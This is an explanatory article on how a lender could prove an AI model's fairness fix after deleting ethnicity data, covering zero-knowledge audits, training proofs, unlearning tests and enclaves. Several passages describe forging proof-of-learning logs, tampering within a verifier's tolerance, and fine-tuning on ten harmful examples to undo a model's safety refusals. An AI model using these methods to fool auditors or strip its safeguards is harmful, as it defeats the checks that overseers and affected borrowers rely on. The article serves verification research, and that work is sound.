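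OATH, Franzese and colleagues' system, uses live proofs, in which the auditor holds secret keys that authenticate the provider's hidden values. Anyone who knows those keys can fake a record of the proof. If an auditor used OATH to check our lender and then closed, the officer would have only the auditor's word that the lender had passed. The other three systems produce proofs that an outsider can check later.

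### Four systems and what they cost

The systems prove different things, and only two of them, ZkAudit and OATH, could prove the lender's actual claim.

| System | What it proves | Does it need individual records? | Transferable? | Reported cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The result of any chosen function of the data and model | Yes | Yes | $108 for a demographic audit of 1,020 images | MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier |
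| FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues | That one customer's decision doesn't depend on a protected trait, within a stated range | Only that customer's | Yes | 1.17 minutes per customer on German credit data | 130 parameters |
| OATH, by Franzese and colleagues | That the gap between groups is below a limit | Yes | No | 0.23 seconds per customer, plus about 83 minutes per audit for a simple model | 42.5 million parameters (estimated, not run) |
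| FairZK, by Zhang and colleagues | An upper limit on the gap | No, only group statistics | Yes | 343 seconds for the largest model | 47 million parameters |

ZkAudit is the most flexible. Its demographic audit used images of flowers, so it tested only the cost, which was about 10 cents per image. At that rate, a developer would pay about $420 to audit an image classifier on 4,000 pictures, and twice that to audit both the old and new versions. ZkAudit can also prove that a model was trained on a committed dataset.

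FairProof gives each customer a personal certificate stating how far their other details could change, whatever the value of the protected trait, before the model's decision might change. This would give our lender's applicants very little information, because the lender's model doesn't use ethnicity as an input and the certificate would measure only how close an applicant was to the cutoff. FairProof treats a postcode as an ordinary detail, so a model that penalised minority districts could still receive good certificates. Each certificate is small, at 43.5 kilobytes, but even a full set wouldn't measure the gap.

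FairZK is the only one of the four that could work after the deletion. It needs the model's weights and two statistics for each input: the difference between the two groups' averages, and the furthest that anyone lies from their own group's average. For logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, the fairness score is

score = ¼ × |sum of wᵢδᵢ| + ½ × (sum of |wᵢ|Δᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of input i, δᵢ is the difference in averages and Δᵢ is the furthest distance. If the lender kept these statistics, it could prove the score of a model it built years later. They would need protection, though, because each Δᵢ comes from one real person with an extreme value.

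The score is a very loose upper limit on the gap. For one neural network with a true gap of 0.7 percentage points, the score was 54.79, which means only that the gap was below 5,479 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the score to compare similar models. In their tests, among models of the same type trained on the same dataset, the model with the lower score always had the smaller gap. But when the gap fell from 9.5 points to 0.7, the score fell only from 56.99 to 54.79.

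The formula also makes it easy for a dishonest provider to cheat. Logistic regression with the usual 50% cutoff approves an applicant if the weighted sum is above zero, so halving every weight halves the formula's score without changing any decision. The lender could therefore show an improved score without fixing anything. FairZK's speed on large models is also of little help to the lender.

Zhang and colleagues also built a more direct method as a benchmark, which suits the lender much better. It proves the model's output for every person in the dataset and then the gap between the groups. On 5,278 records from an American criminal justice dataset, it took 0.48 seconds for logistic regression and 1.73 seconds for a small neural network, using one core of a laptop processor. Checking either proof took less than a quarter of a second, though the proofs were 115 and 231 megabytes. The lender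 has fewer records and two models, so it could prove its exact gaps within seconds. Checking thousands of hashes inside the proof would add time. In OATH, an audit that checked 7,600 hashes took about 5,000 seconds in total, and at that rate the lender's 4,000 would take about three quarters of an hour. A lender with a compact credit-scoring model can't reasonably object to that much computing time.

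Franzese and colleagues put the time to prove one decision by a network of 42.5 million parameters at 535 seconds. At that rate, proving 4,000 decisions would take about 25 days. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs 15 minutes and graphics processors for one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model. Testing that model on 4,000 prompts would take almost 42 days, or about a day with 42 sets of machines. These figures date from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems may be faster. Sealed hardware needs less computation, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

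### Correct proofs about the wrong people

A lender can follow all six steps correctly with a worthless test file. Because the lender has both models, it could generate imaginary applicants until the old model refused 160 minority applicants and the new one refused 104. The proof would still be valid, because it applies to whatever file the lender committed to, whether or not the applicants are real.

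The lender could also choose real people selectively. Suppose it had 5,000 creditworthy minority applicants and never repaired the model, which still wrongly refuses a fifth of them. The lender could pick 104 of the 1,000 refused applicants and 696 of the 4,000 approved ones, then prove an error rate of 13% on those 800.

False ethnicity labels would be harder to notice. If the lender swaps the labels of 45 refused minority applicants and 45 approved majority applicants in its original file, the old model's wrongful refusals become 115 of 800 and 429 of 3,200. The gap falls from eight points to just under one, although the model is the same and only 90 of the 4,000 labels are false. Every applicant is real and the total number of refusals is unchanged, so rerunning the model on a copy of the file without the ethnicity column would not expose the false labels.

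Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list manipulated data among ZkAudit's limitations, and say that a complete audit also has to verify where the data came from. The proof is still useful. An honest lender that tested the wrong model file or added up a column incorrectly would find out when it tried to prove the result. A dishonest lender would have to falsify a dataset, which is riskier than changing a number on a slide because colleagues may notice. But the officer can't tell from the proof whether the lender falsified the data, so evidence about the data has to come from somewhere else.

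### Customers who keep their own evidence

OATH addresses this by involving the customers. When someone applies for a loan, they sign their application, and the lender signs its decision. The customer then hashes the application, the decision and some random numbers, and sends the hash to the auditor. The auditor learns nothing from the hash at this stage, but if the lender later changes the record, it will no longer match the hash.

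At audit time, the lender commits to all its applications and decisions and proves that the gap between groups is below the limit. The auditor then has it prove, for a random sample from each group, that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's hash. To shift the gap by an amount ε, the lender has to falsify at least a share ε/2 of one group's records, because the gap is the difference between two rates. If the auditor checks ν records in each group, the chance of catching the lender is at least

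1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

If a lender hides a gap of seven percentage points, ε is 0.07, and 130 checks in each group give a 99% chance of catching it. Franzese and colleagues used 7,600 checks, 3,800 in each group. With that many, a lender that shifted the gap by one percentage point would escape detection about once in 187 million attempts.

This is strong protection against altered records, but it depends on assumptions that a determined lender could break. Franzese and colleagues assume that nobody creates fake customers and that the lender, the auditor and the customers don't collude. If the lender added 431 fake minority applicants, all approved, to its 800 real ones, the refusal rate would fall from 20% to 13%, and each fake applicant would have a matching hash.

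The method also only partly fits our lender's problem. Customers have to send their hashes when they apply, so the lender can't use the method for a model it replaced last year. A customer can confirm what they told the lender and what it decided, but not whether they would have repaid the loan, so the hashes support a claim about approval rates more directly than one about wrongful refusals. The lender would also need every customer's ethnicity and have to keep it until the audit, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to collect as little data as possible and delete it early.

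The audit is also a live proof. Franzese and colleagues note that customers could publish their hashes on a web server instead of sending them to the auditor. In principle, the lender could then give a transferable proof that its records match the published hashes, and the officer could check it years later. None of the four systems does this. Publishing the hashes would also leave a public hash of each customer's ethnicity and loan application, which the EDPB would treat as personal data at least until everyone who held the salt, including the customer, had deleted it.

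### Signatures from outside

Having an outside source sign each record also makes invented data harder to use. For example, a credit bureau could sign an applicant's repayment history, and the lender's proof could also show that every signature is valid without revealing any of the records to the officer.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, explains that a system that fetches outside data can prove which source the data came from, but not that the source was right. If the credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name, its signatures on both wrong records will still be valid. Still, an officer may reasonably trust the bureau more than the lender if the bureau has no stake in the lender's repair.

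Ethnicity is the hardest item to get signed, since few outside bodies in Europe hold it for individual applicants. Applicants could sign their own answers, which would make relabelling difficult, but they would need signing keys that the lender couldn't create for them, such as those in a national electronic identity scheme.

Signatures also don't stop a lender that has 5,000 signed minority records from testing only the 800 that suit it. To prevent this, the source would also have to sign a complete list, such as everyone whose credit file the lender requested between January and June. The lender could then prove that it had tested everyone on the list or had followed a stated rule for leaving some out.

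### Letting chance choose the applicants

Selection is easier to prevent if the lender doesn't choose the test applicants. It could first commit to a list of everyone who applied between January and June and whom it judged creditworthy, which requires no ethnicity data. A public source of random numbers would then determine which 4,000 people are tested, and the lender would ask for their ethnicity only after that. It would have to report how many declined to answer, since otherwise it could claim that inconvenient applicants had not replied.

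The random numbers must come from outside the lender. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use timestamped public random numbers to fix the order in which a model reads its training data, and suggest the root of the Merkle tree as a substitute. That substitute would be dangerous for choosing applicants or audit samples, because the lender could change one salt, get a new root and therefore a new sample, and repeat until it liked the result. Each attempt takes about a dozen hashes, so an ordinary computer could make 187 million attempts in minutes, and odds of one in 187 million would give little protection.

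Even with a random draw, someone has to check the labels before the deletion. After the lender has published its root, an auditor could pick applicants at random and compare each one's committed ethnicity with the ethnicity they report themselves. If 45 of the 800 people labelled as minority applicants belong to the majority, checking 52 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single wrong label might be an honest mistake, so the auditor would want to check more people before accusing anyone.

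A data protection authority could check the labels itself. An outside auditor is not allowed to see the lender's ethnicity data, but each applicant has a right under the GDPR to a copy of their own data, and could ask the lender for their row, their salt and the 12 hashes that link them to the root. If an applicant chose to share these, the auditor could check the label without receiving anything from the lender. The prohibition appears to bind the lender and not the applicant, though no regulator seems to have addressed this arrangement.

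Combining the random draw with a check on the labels answers most of the objection about false data, and even a small lender could afford it. It doesn't correct the lender's judgement of who was creditworthy.

### When the cryptography ages

The lender may need its proof for ten years or more, and cryptography weakens as computers and methods of attack improve. The EDPB warns that even perfectly implemented encryption "will be overtaken by time" if a blockchain keeps the data indefinitely. Someone could then recover the lender's deleted data or forge a proof.

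A forgery made in 2040 doesn't discredit a proof that existed in 2026, when nobody could forge one, but the officer must be sure of the date, so the timestamp matters as much as the proof. A timestamp that uses only digital signatures can also become forgeable, so the lender would be wise to have a second record of the date, for example by depositing a copy of the proof with a regulator or printing its hash in a newspaper. A public blockchain could also work, but the EDPB says organisations should use one for personal data only if public access is necessary for their purpose.

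The test file and the models need different kinds of protection, because no commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Someone's ethnicity remains sensitive for life, so the commitment to the test file should be perfectly hiding. It needs to be binding only until the lender has finished and dated the proof, since nobody will open it afterwards. The model commitments must stay binding until the officer opens them years later, or the lender could present a different model as the one it tested. The lender still has the model files and the proof, so it can hash them again with a newer function and timestamp the results while the old function is still secure.

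Smaller proofs tend to stay secure for less time. ZkAudit's proofs are about 9 kilobytes for each training step on an image, but they rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. They also depend on a shared set of public numbers that more than 75 participants helped to generate. The participants could forge proofs only if all of them had kept and pooled their secrets. A variant avoids the shared numbers, but its proofs are larger and equally vulnerable to quantum computers. FairZK's method relies on hash functions and error-correcting codes, which should resist a quantum computer better, but its proof for the largest model takes up 1,175 megabytes. The extra storage is worthwhile for a file that the lender makes once and may need for a decade.

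All four systems are research prototypes, and the program that checks a proof may stop running on the officer's computer while the mathematics is still sound. The lender should archive that program, its source code and a written description of the equations, so that a specialist could write a new checker if the old one stopped working.

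## Evidence that the model was changed as claimed

A proof that the new model wrongly refused 104 minority applicants instead of 160 doesn't show how the lender changed the model. Suppose the lender tells the risk officer that it found 200 old loan records with biased labels, removed them from the training data and retrained the model. It might instead have trained the new model on the 4,000 test applicants, which would close the gap for those people and perhaps for nobody else. To find out which happened, the officer needs records of the training run, or a test that can find traces of the 200 records in the model.

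### Repeating the training

The simplest check is to rerun the training and see whether it produces the same model. Deleting the ethnicity data doesn't always prevent this, because many repairs use that data only to measure the gap between ethnic groups. A lender that trained on ordinary loan records may be able to keep them, and retraining a small credit-scoring model is usually quick.

Other repairs use ethnicity in the training itself, for example by giving each minority applicant's record extra weight. If every minority record has a weight of 1.5 and every other record a weight of 1, the weights show which applicants belong to a minority. The lender would then have to delete the weights along with the ethnicity column, and nobody could repeat the training.

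Repeating the training of a large neural network rarely gives exactly the same parameters. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so they round differently, and the differences build up over thousands of steps. A verifier who repeats the training therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a dishonest developer can try to hide changes within that tolerance.

### Proof-of-learning

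*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way to check a long training run without repeating all of it. The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters, every k steps. It also logs the records used in each step, fingerprints of those records, and the training settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The steps pass if the distance between the two is below a threshold δ. To save time, the verifier repeats only the largest updates from each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged log would contain big jumps.

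The scheme's security rested on experiments suggesting that forging a log would take at least as much computation as real training. A few months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forgeries that take less. A forger who has the finished model and the training data invents a starting point and places false checkpoints along a line between it and the finished model, so close together that each is within δ of the next. The forger then alters the training records slightly until repeating the steps hardly moves the parameters.

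*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that this attack works only if the forger can choose k, so a verifier can defeat it by setting k low. The paper then presents attacks that work across different settings with a fraction of the computation. It also shows that a forger can control which updates are largest, and therefore which ones the verifier repeats. It concludes that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

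A lender that never did the retraining could forge a log in much the same way. Deleting the training records causes a more basic problem, because the verifier needs them to repeat any step. Without them, the officer can check that the log has no missing entries but can't replay it.

### Replaying after training

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) fixes some of these weaknesses for companies that pay someone else to train their model. The provider saves checkpoints at regular intervals, such as every 2,000 steps, and publishes a commitment to all of them. A committee then repeats the training in a randomly chosen share of the intervals, perhaps 5%. The committee compares gradients, the changes that training would make to the parameters next, because differences between the parameters can be too small to notice. It sets the tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differ across ten kinds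 of graphics processor.

In one experiment, an attacker tried to change a language model's answers to chosen questions while staying within the verifier's tolerance. With checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, every attack got past a check in the style of proof-of-learning, but none succeeded against OVIG. For a million-step run on a small part of the model, OVIG needed 46 gibibytes of storage and added 14.3% to the computation. The researchers also showed that an ordinary accuracy test can miss this kind of tampering. When an attacker changed all ten chosen predictions of an image classifier, its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

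OVIG doesn't work once the training data are gone. Su and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the checkpoints and any data needed for replay. OVIG also offers no privacy when the committee opens an interval. If the lender's training data included ethnicity, the lender couldn't show the data to an outside committee even before the deletion.

The random checks also rely on a deposit that the provider loses if caught. A lender that falsified one interval would have a 5% chance of being caught. If honest runs fail 0.5% of the time, the researchers' formula would require a lender that stood to gain €1 million from a fake repair to deposit about €21 million. That might be reasonable for a cloud company with many customers, but few lenders would agree to it.

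### Replaying during training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid the need for stored data by doing the replay while the training is still running. A recording program on the developer's machine handles each update as follows:

1. It records fingerprints of the parameters, the training state and the batch of data.
2. The developer's software performs the update, and the program records fingerprints of the result.
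3. The program calculates a random number from these records. In 1% of cases the number selects the update for checking, and the developer can't know this until the result is on record.
4. If the number selects the update, the program repeats it and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the one before.

A later verifier needs the chain of records, the model's starting state and the final weights, but not the training data. Recording slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter language model by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

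The protection depends on how many updates the developer falsifies. If 1% of updates are checked, a run with 500 false updates has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.7%, of going undetected, but a run with ten has about a 90% chance. A lender whose model needs only a few hundred updates should have all of them checked, which would take little work.

The officer also has to trust the recording program, since it runs on the lender's machine. In the fast version, Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to hide its secret keys and assume the developer can't extract or alter them. A slower version would replace this assumption with a cryptographic proof.

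A verifier can also use the chain to check whether a particular record was in the training data. This would settle whether the lender trained on its test applicants, but only if someone looked up all 4,000 before the deletion and saved the results. The same feature creates a privacy risk, because anyone could guess the contents of a loan record and test the guess against the fingerprints, as with unsalted hashes. The risk is smaller for the long passages of text that Liu and Sharma designed the system for, which are hard to guess. Removing the fingerprints later would break the signed chain, so the lender would have to keep ethnicity out of them from the start.

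### Proving the training

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step of the training instead of a sample. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models adapted with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additions to it. The developer commits to the dataset and publishes fingerprints of the starting model and the training settings. It then produces a proof for each update, showing that the update used records from the committed dataset and followed the declared settings, and merges these proofs into one.

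The verifier checks the final proof against the fingerprints and the commitment, so the check still works after the developer deletes the data. The proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than a fifth of a second to verify. Generating it takes 17 to 31 seconds per training step. At that rate, one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take 15 to 27 hours if a single machine proved the steps one after another. The developer can also prove that it stayed within a quota, such as a maximum number of examples from one source, without revealing which examples it used.

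A lender is more likely to use decision trees than a language model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof for XGBoost, a widely used program that creates a series of trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The proof checks, without repeating the training, that every split in the finished trees was the best one available for the committed data and that every leaf has the right value. The researchers tested it on three datasets, including one on credit defaults.

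ZKBoost replaces XGBoost's arithmetic with a fixed-point version that always rounds the same way, so that there is only one correct result. Its accuracy was within 1% of the standard program's. The lender's remaining gap is only one percentage point, so the lender should measure it again on the version used in the proof. ZKBoost's proof is live, like OATH's, but the general method can use other proof systems, one of which could presumably produce a transferable proof.

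Proofs of training, like proofs about a test file, don't show that the data are real. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that they rely on trusted sources or additional proofs for this.

The officer may care more about the result of training than the process. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from proofs of a single property, such as the score a committed model reaches on inputs that an auditor chooses. The computation needed to prove the score doesn't depend on how long the training took. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such a proof for language models, which third parties can check later. The proof needs only the weights and some new inputs, so a developer can produce it years after deleting the training data. But it can't show which change produced the score, and a score for each ethnic group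 would require new ethnicity data.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

If no training records survive, the officer has only the models to examine. Suppose the lender removed the influence of the 200 biased records by machine unlearning, which is quicker than retraining. Researchers have worked for years on how to check such methods. The lender used the ethnicity column only for testing, so the model never learned from it and there is nothing to unlearn.

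The usual check is a membership test. A model generally has a lower prediction error, called the loss, on its training records than on similar records it has never seen. An auditor compares the losses of the deleted records with those of unseen ones and calculates how often a deleted record has the lower loss. A score of 0.5 means that the test does no better than chance at distinguishing the two groups, and auditors often take this as evidence that the model has forgotten the deleted records.

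In *EMA*, Huang, Li and Li (2021) trained a model on five sets of 2,000 images of handwritten digits, then tested whether it retained information about each of those sets and two unseen ones. Their method, which combined three measures of how well the model handled each image, classified all seven sets correctly. It also gave the right answers for chest X-rays, where an earlier method wrongly reported that the model had forgotten five sets it was trained on. But both methods require the auditor to run the deleted records through the model, and our officer doesn't have those records.

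### What a score near chance means

Even an auditor who has the records can misread the result. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a collection of scientific abstracts and a collection of book excerpts. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 records, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on only 800 of them. This second model had never seen the other 200 during fine-tuning, so it showed what a successful deletion looks like. They repeated this three times for each pairing of model and collection.

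The membership test should have given the retrained models a score near 0.5, and Gulati and Wunder accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55. On the abstracts, the scores were 0.474 for Llama and 0.473 for Qwen. On the books, they were 0.122 and 0.257, so the test wrongly suggested that the models had memorized records they had never trained on.

The likely cause was the choice of unseen excerpts. The 200 deleted excerpts came from the same pool of books as the 800 that the models kept, while the unseen excerpts came from other books. When the researchers compared the deleted excerpts with unused ones from the same pool, Qwen's score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this comparison only after seeing the problem, and only for Qwen. The lender could make a similar mistake by comparing its 200 deleted records, all from old loans, with records of recent applicants.

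A good score can also mean that the unlearning has ruined the model. Gulati and Wunder therefore calculate how far the loss on the deleted records has moved towards that of the retrained model:

shift = (loss after unlearning − original loss) / (loss after retraining − original loss)

If the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.5 for the retrained model and 2.3 for the unlearned model, the shift is 0.6. To pass, a model must have a shift of at least 0.5 on the deleted records and between -0.2 and 0.2 on the kept ones, measured on the same scale. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text, must also rise by no more than 10%.

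On the abstracts with Llama, three common unlearning methods failed at every setting tested. One method trains the model to do worse on the deleted records and better on the kept ones. At four of the seven strengths tested, its average membership score was near chance, but perplexity on the kept records was between 13 and 49 million times its original value. An auditor who looked only at membership would have approved these four broken models. The tests covered only small models, three methods and one way of fine-tuning, so they don't show that unlearning always fails.

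The researchers also measured how much the loss moves for reasons unrelated to deletion:

| Model | Were the 200 records removed? | Shift on abstracts | Shift on books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained again on all 1,000 records with different randomness | No | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Original model after a routine update with 200 new records | No | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retrained without the 200 records | Yes | 1 | 1 |
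| Retrained without them, then given the same update | Yes | 0.911 | 0.947 |

A routine update can look like a small amount of unlearning when none was done, and it can make complete unlearning look incomplete. An auditor who tests a model after four years of updates therefore can't tell how much of the change came from the unlearning.

### What to save before deleting the records

The lender can preserve most of this evidence if it runs the tests while it still has the records.

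| What to save | What a later auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model before and after the unlearning, copied before any update | Confirm that the parameters changed, and test both models on new data |
| The starting model, if the lender fine-tuned one | Recalculate membership scores, which compare each loss with the starting model's |
| A model retrained without the deleted records | See what a successful deletion would have looked like |
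| The losses of the deleted, kept and unseen records under each model | Recalculate the membership score and the shift without the records |
| A description of how the lender chose the unseen records | Judge whether the comparison was fair |

Lenders are most likely to leave out the retrained model, because they use unlearning to avoid the computation that retraining requires. A compact credit-scoring model takes so little compute to retrain that the lender should use the retrained model and skip the unlearning.

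Anyone with the models could match the saved losses to loan records, as with exact model scores. The lender can reduce this risk by saving only the number of records in each range of losses. These counts are enough to calculate an approximate membership score, though with only 200 records, some ranges may contain a single person. The losses also apply only to the models the lender tested at the time, so an auditor can't use them to test a later model.

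Keeping both models also creates a privacy risk. When Gulati and Wunder compared the models from before and after an exact deletion, their two best methods ranked deleted records above kept ones more than 99% of the time. If one record in a hundred had been deleted, 37% to 79% of the flagged records would be deleted ones. An insider with both models and a list of past borrowers could therefore make a fair guess at whose records the lender removed. The lender should restrict access to the archived models and preferably store them apart from its customer files.

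### Inspections and fines

Regulators can't run tests like these on every company. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model the problem as a game between an operator that has to remove records from its model and an auditor who may inspect it. The operator chooses how thoroughly to remove them, measured by a number ε that is zero for complete removal. More thorough removal makes the model less accurate. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, m, and pays for each one. If any inspection fails, the operator pays a fine and has to do the unlearning properly. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of catching the operator is

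1 − e^(−mε)

If the operator does almost everything required and ε is 0.1, one inspection has about a 10% chance of detecting the shortfall, and the auditor needs 23 inspections for a 90% chance. If ε is 1, three inspections give a 95% chance.

When fines are high and operators have to delete a large share of their data, the auditor may do best to inspect less as that share grows. Operators lose more accuracy as they delete more, so they unlearn less thoroughly, which makes them easier to catch. Higher fines improve compliance, but each increase helps less than the one before.

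Lin and colleagues also find that auditors do better if they announce the number of inspections in advance. In a simulation based on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, this raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% compared with an approach that ignored the operator's strategy. But the payoff includes fines collected and inspection costs as well as compliance. An auditor who cares enough about money will announce fewer inspections, and operators will then unlearn less thoroughly than if the number had stayed secret. A regulator that aims to protect borrowers should therefore be wary of announcing the number.

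The formula assumes that inspections are independent and that each uses the best possible test, but the researchers acknowledge that a second membership test on the same model may repeat the mistakes of the first. It also assumes that the auditor can still test for the deleted records. If the records are gone and the lender saved nothing, an inspection may have almost no chance of finding a false claim, and a larger fine will hardly deter a lender that doesn't expect to be caught. To deter false claims, a regulator would have to inspect some lenders before they delete their data.

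### How later changes undo a fix

Later fine-tuning can undo a fix that worked. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton and other institutions fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model began to comply with requests that its safety training had taught it to refuse. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safety training, but to a lesser extent.

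Compression can have a similar effect. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general performance. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83% after the researchers compressed them by storing each parameter in four bits. Unlearning often changes parameters only slightly, and rounding can reverse small changes. For example, if unlearning moves a parameter from 0.51 to 0.54 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5. Compression can also affect some groups more than others. Sara Hooker and colleagues at Google found in 2020 that compressing image classifiers hardly changed their overall accuracy but greatly increased errors for under-represented groups.

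These studies used neural networks, and a small credit-scoring model rarely needs compression. Routine retraining is more likely to undo the lender's fix. If an engineer removed the 200 biased records from a copy of the training data but not from the database, the next retraining will bring them back. New loan records may also have the same kind of biased labels. The lender therefore needs to correct both the model and the process that supplies its data.

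### Linking each release to the fix

To check whether the tested model is still in use, the officer needs a fingerprint of its weights, such as a hash of the model file. The lender should store this fingerprint with the results of the fix and add an entry for every later release. Each entry should contain the fingerprints of the new model and the one before it, a description of what changed, and any new measurement of the gap. Akgül and colleagues link the steps of a training run in this way, and Liu and Sharma's verifier checks that the fingerprint of the final weights appears in the training record.

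If the current model's hash matches the one stored with the fix, its weights are the ones the lender tested. A mismatch tells the officer only that the file is different. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash but not the decisions, while a small update could change the hash and bring back the whole eight-point gap. After a mismatch, the officer would look for the first release without a new measurement, because the evidence for the fix ends there. If the lender still has the old model, the officer can compare it with the current one on new applicants.

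A new refusal threshold or a change to the code that prepares the inputs can reopen the gap without altering the weights, so each entry should also include the threshold and a fingerprint of that code. Even then, a matching file in the archive doesn't prove that the lender's servers are running it. Proving that takes a signed release record or an attestation from the hardware.

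## Attestations by hardware and by people

An attestation is a signed statement that someone did or measured something. The risk officer would like one from the day the lender tested its models on the ethnicity data and another showing which model its servers run now. A chip or a person can sign either statement.

### How a chip could witness the test

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what is running inside. The chip also contains a secret signing key that the owner shouldn't be able to extract, and anyone can check its signatures with the help of the chip maker's public key. The lender could use an enclave as follows:

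1. It publishes the program that will run both models on the test file and count wrongful refusals.
2. It starts the enclave with that program, and the chip measures the program by calculating its hash.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs the public one together with the program's hash. The lender now knows that only the published program can read what it sends.
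4. The lender encrypts both models and the test file and sends them in.
5. The program hashes each file, runs the models and counts the refusals.
6. The chip signs a record containing the hashes of the program, the models and the test file, along with the four counts.
7. The enclave shuts down and keeps nothing. The lender publishes the record with a timestamp and deletes the original test file.

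The officer can check the signature years later, as they could with a transferable zero-knowledge proof. The lender's computer runs the test without having to prove every calculation, so the method is practical for larger models. As with a commitment, the lender should add a secret salt to the test file and delete it afterwards.

The record doesn't show that the lender carried out the last step. An enclave can erase its own copy of the ethnicity data, but not the copies on the lender's disks and backups.

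### What two prototypes cost

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind for language models. The auditor supplies the program and the test questions, the developer supplies the model, and neither sees the other's files. In our lender's case, the auditor could still write the program, but the lender would have to supply the test file because it is not allowed to give the ethnicity data to an auditor.

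In the same design, a second enclave runs the model for customers, compares its hash with the one in the audit record, and shuts down if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the audit. A lender using this design could show that its loan decisions come from the model it tested, if the enclave also contained the refusal threshold and the code that prepares the inputs.

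Schnabl and colleagues tested the audit stage on Amazon's enclaves with an eight-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Speed and cost are measured per token, which is a word or part of a word.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct on general knowledge |
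|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. It cost 48 times as much as the graphics processor, mostly because Amazon's enclaves run on ordinary processors. At these rates, a test of 4,000 prompts with 250 tokens each would take just over six days and cost $58. The researchers expect enclaves on graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but didn't measure this.

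The scores were lower because the researchers compressed the model to four bits per parameter to fit it into memory, not because of the enclave. An enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, and the researchers argue that a developer can then use the full model and treat the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. That approximation isn't good enough to support a claim that a model was fixed. Compression can undo a repair or affect some groups more than others, so a developer should test the version it uses.

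Credit-scoring models are far smaller, so *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) is a better guide for our lender. It uses Intel's enclaves to sign entries for model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's training and test results. An accuracy test of a model with about 12,000 parameters on 24,000 census records took 9.7 seconds, and hashing the files and signing the result added 0.03 seconds. The added time doesn't include any slowdown from running the test in an enclave. *Laminator* also defines a signed measurement of the gap between two groups, but doesn't time it. That measurement uses the same kinds of file and returns a single number, so it should take about as long, and the lender's test would probably take seconds.

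*Laminator* can also train a model inside the enclave and sign a record linking the model to its training data and settings. This added at most 0.32% to the training time, though the longest run took 59 hours on an ordinary processor. If the lender had retrained its model this way, the officer could check which training file the lender used without rerunning the training. To show that the 200 biased loan records were gone, the lender would also need a signed comparison of the old and new training files, made before it deleted either.

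Signing every loan decision is harder, because the chip takes about 29 milliseconds per signature, while the small census model takes less than one millisecond to load and produce a decision. The researchers created an ordinary signing key inside the enclave, had the chip attest to it once, and then used the key to sign each decision. This reduced the added time to 0.9 milliseconds.

### Signed release records

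Developers can also sign claims without special hardware. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes two signed lists for each language model. The first describes the training, including the data, code, software versions and settings. The second describes the release, including the file's format, any code inside it, and the results of security scans and basic tests. Both contain the hash of the model file, so nobody can pass them off as claims about another model. Before a model goes into use, a program called a promotion gate checks the lists, then admits the model, sets it aside for review or blocks it. The gate records every decision.

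This is a short position paper with an evaluation plan but no results, and it deals mainly with malicious files and tampered software. A lender could adapt the idea by having the gate block any release that lacks a new measurement of the gap. The officer could then check the gate's records for breaks in the chain of measurements.

These signatures show who made a claim and which file it concerns, but not whether the claim is true. An engineer could measure a gap of eight points and sign a statement that it was one. In an enclave, the engineer can't simply type in a number, because the program has to produce it.

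### What the officer still has to trust

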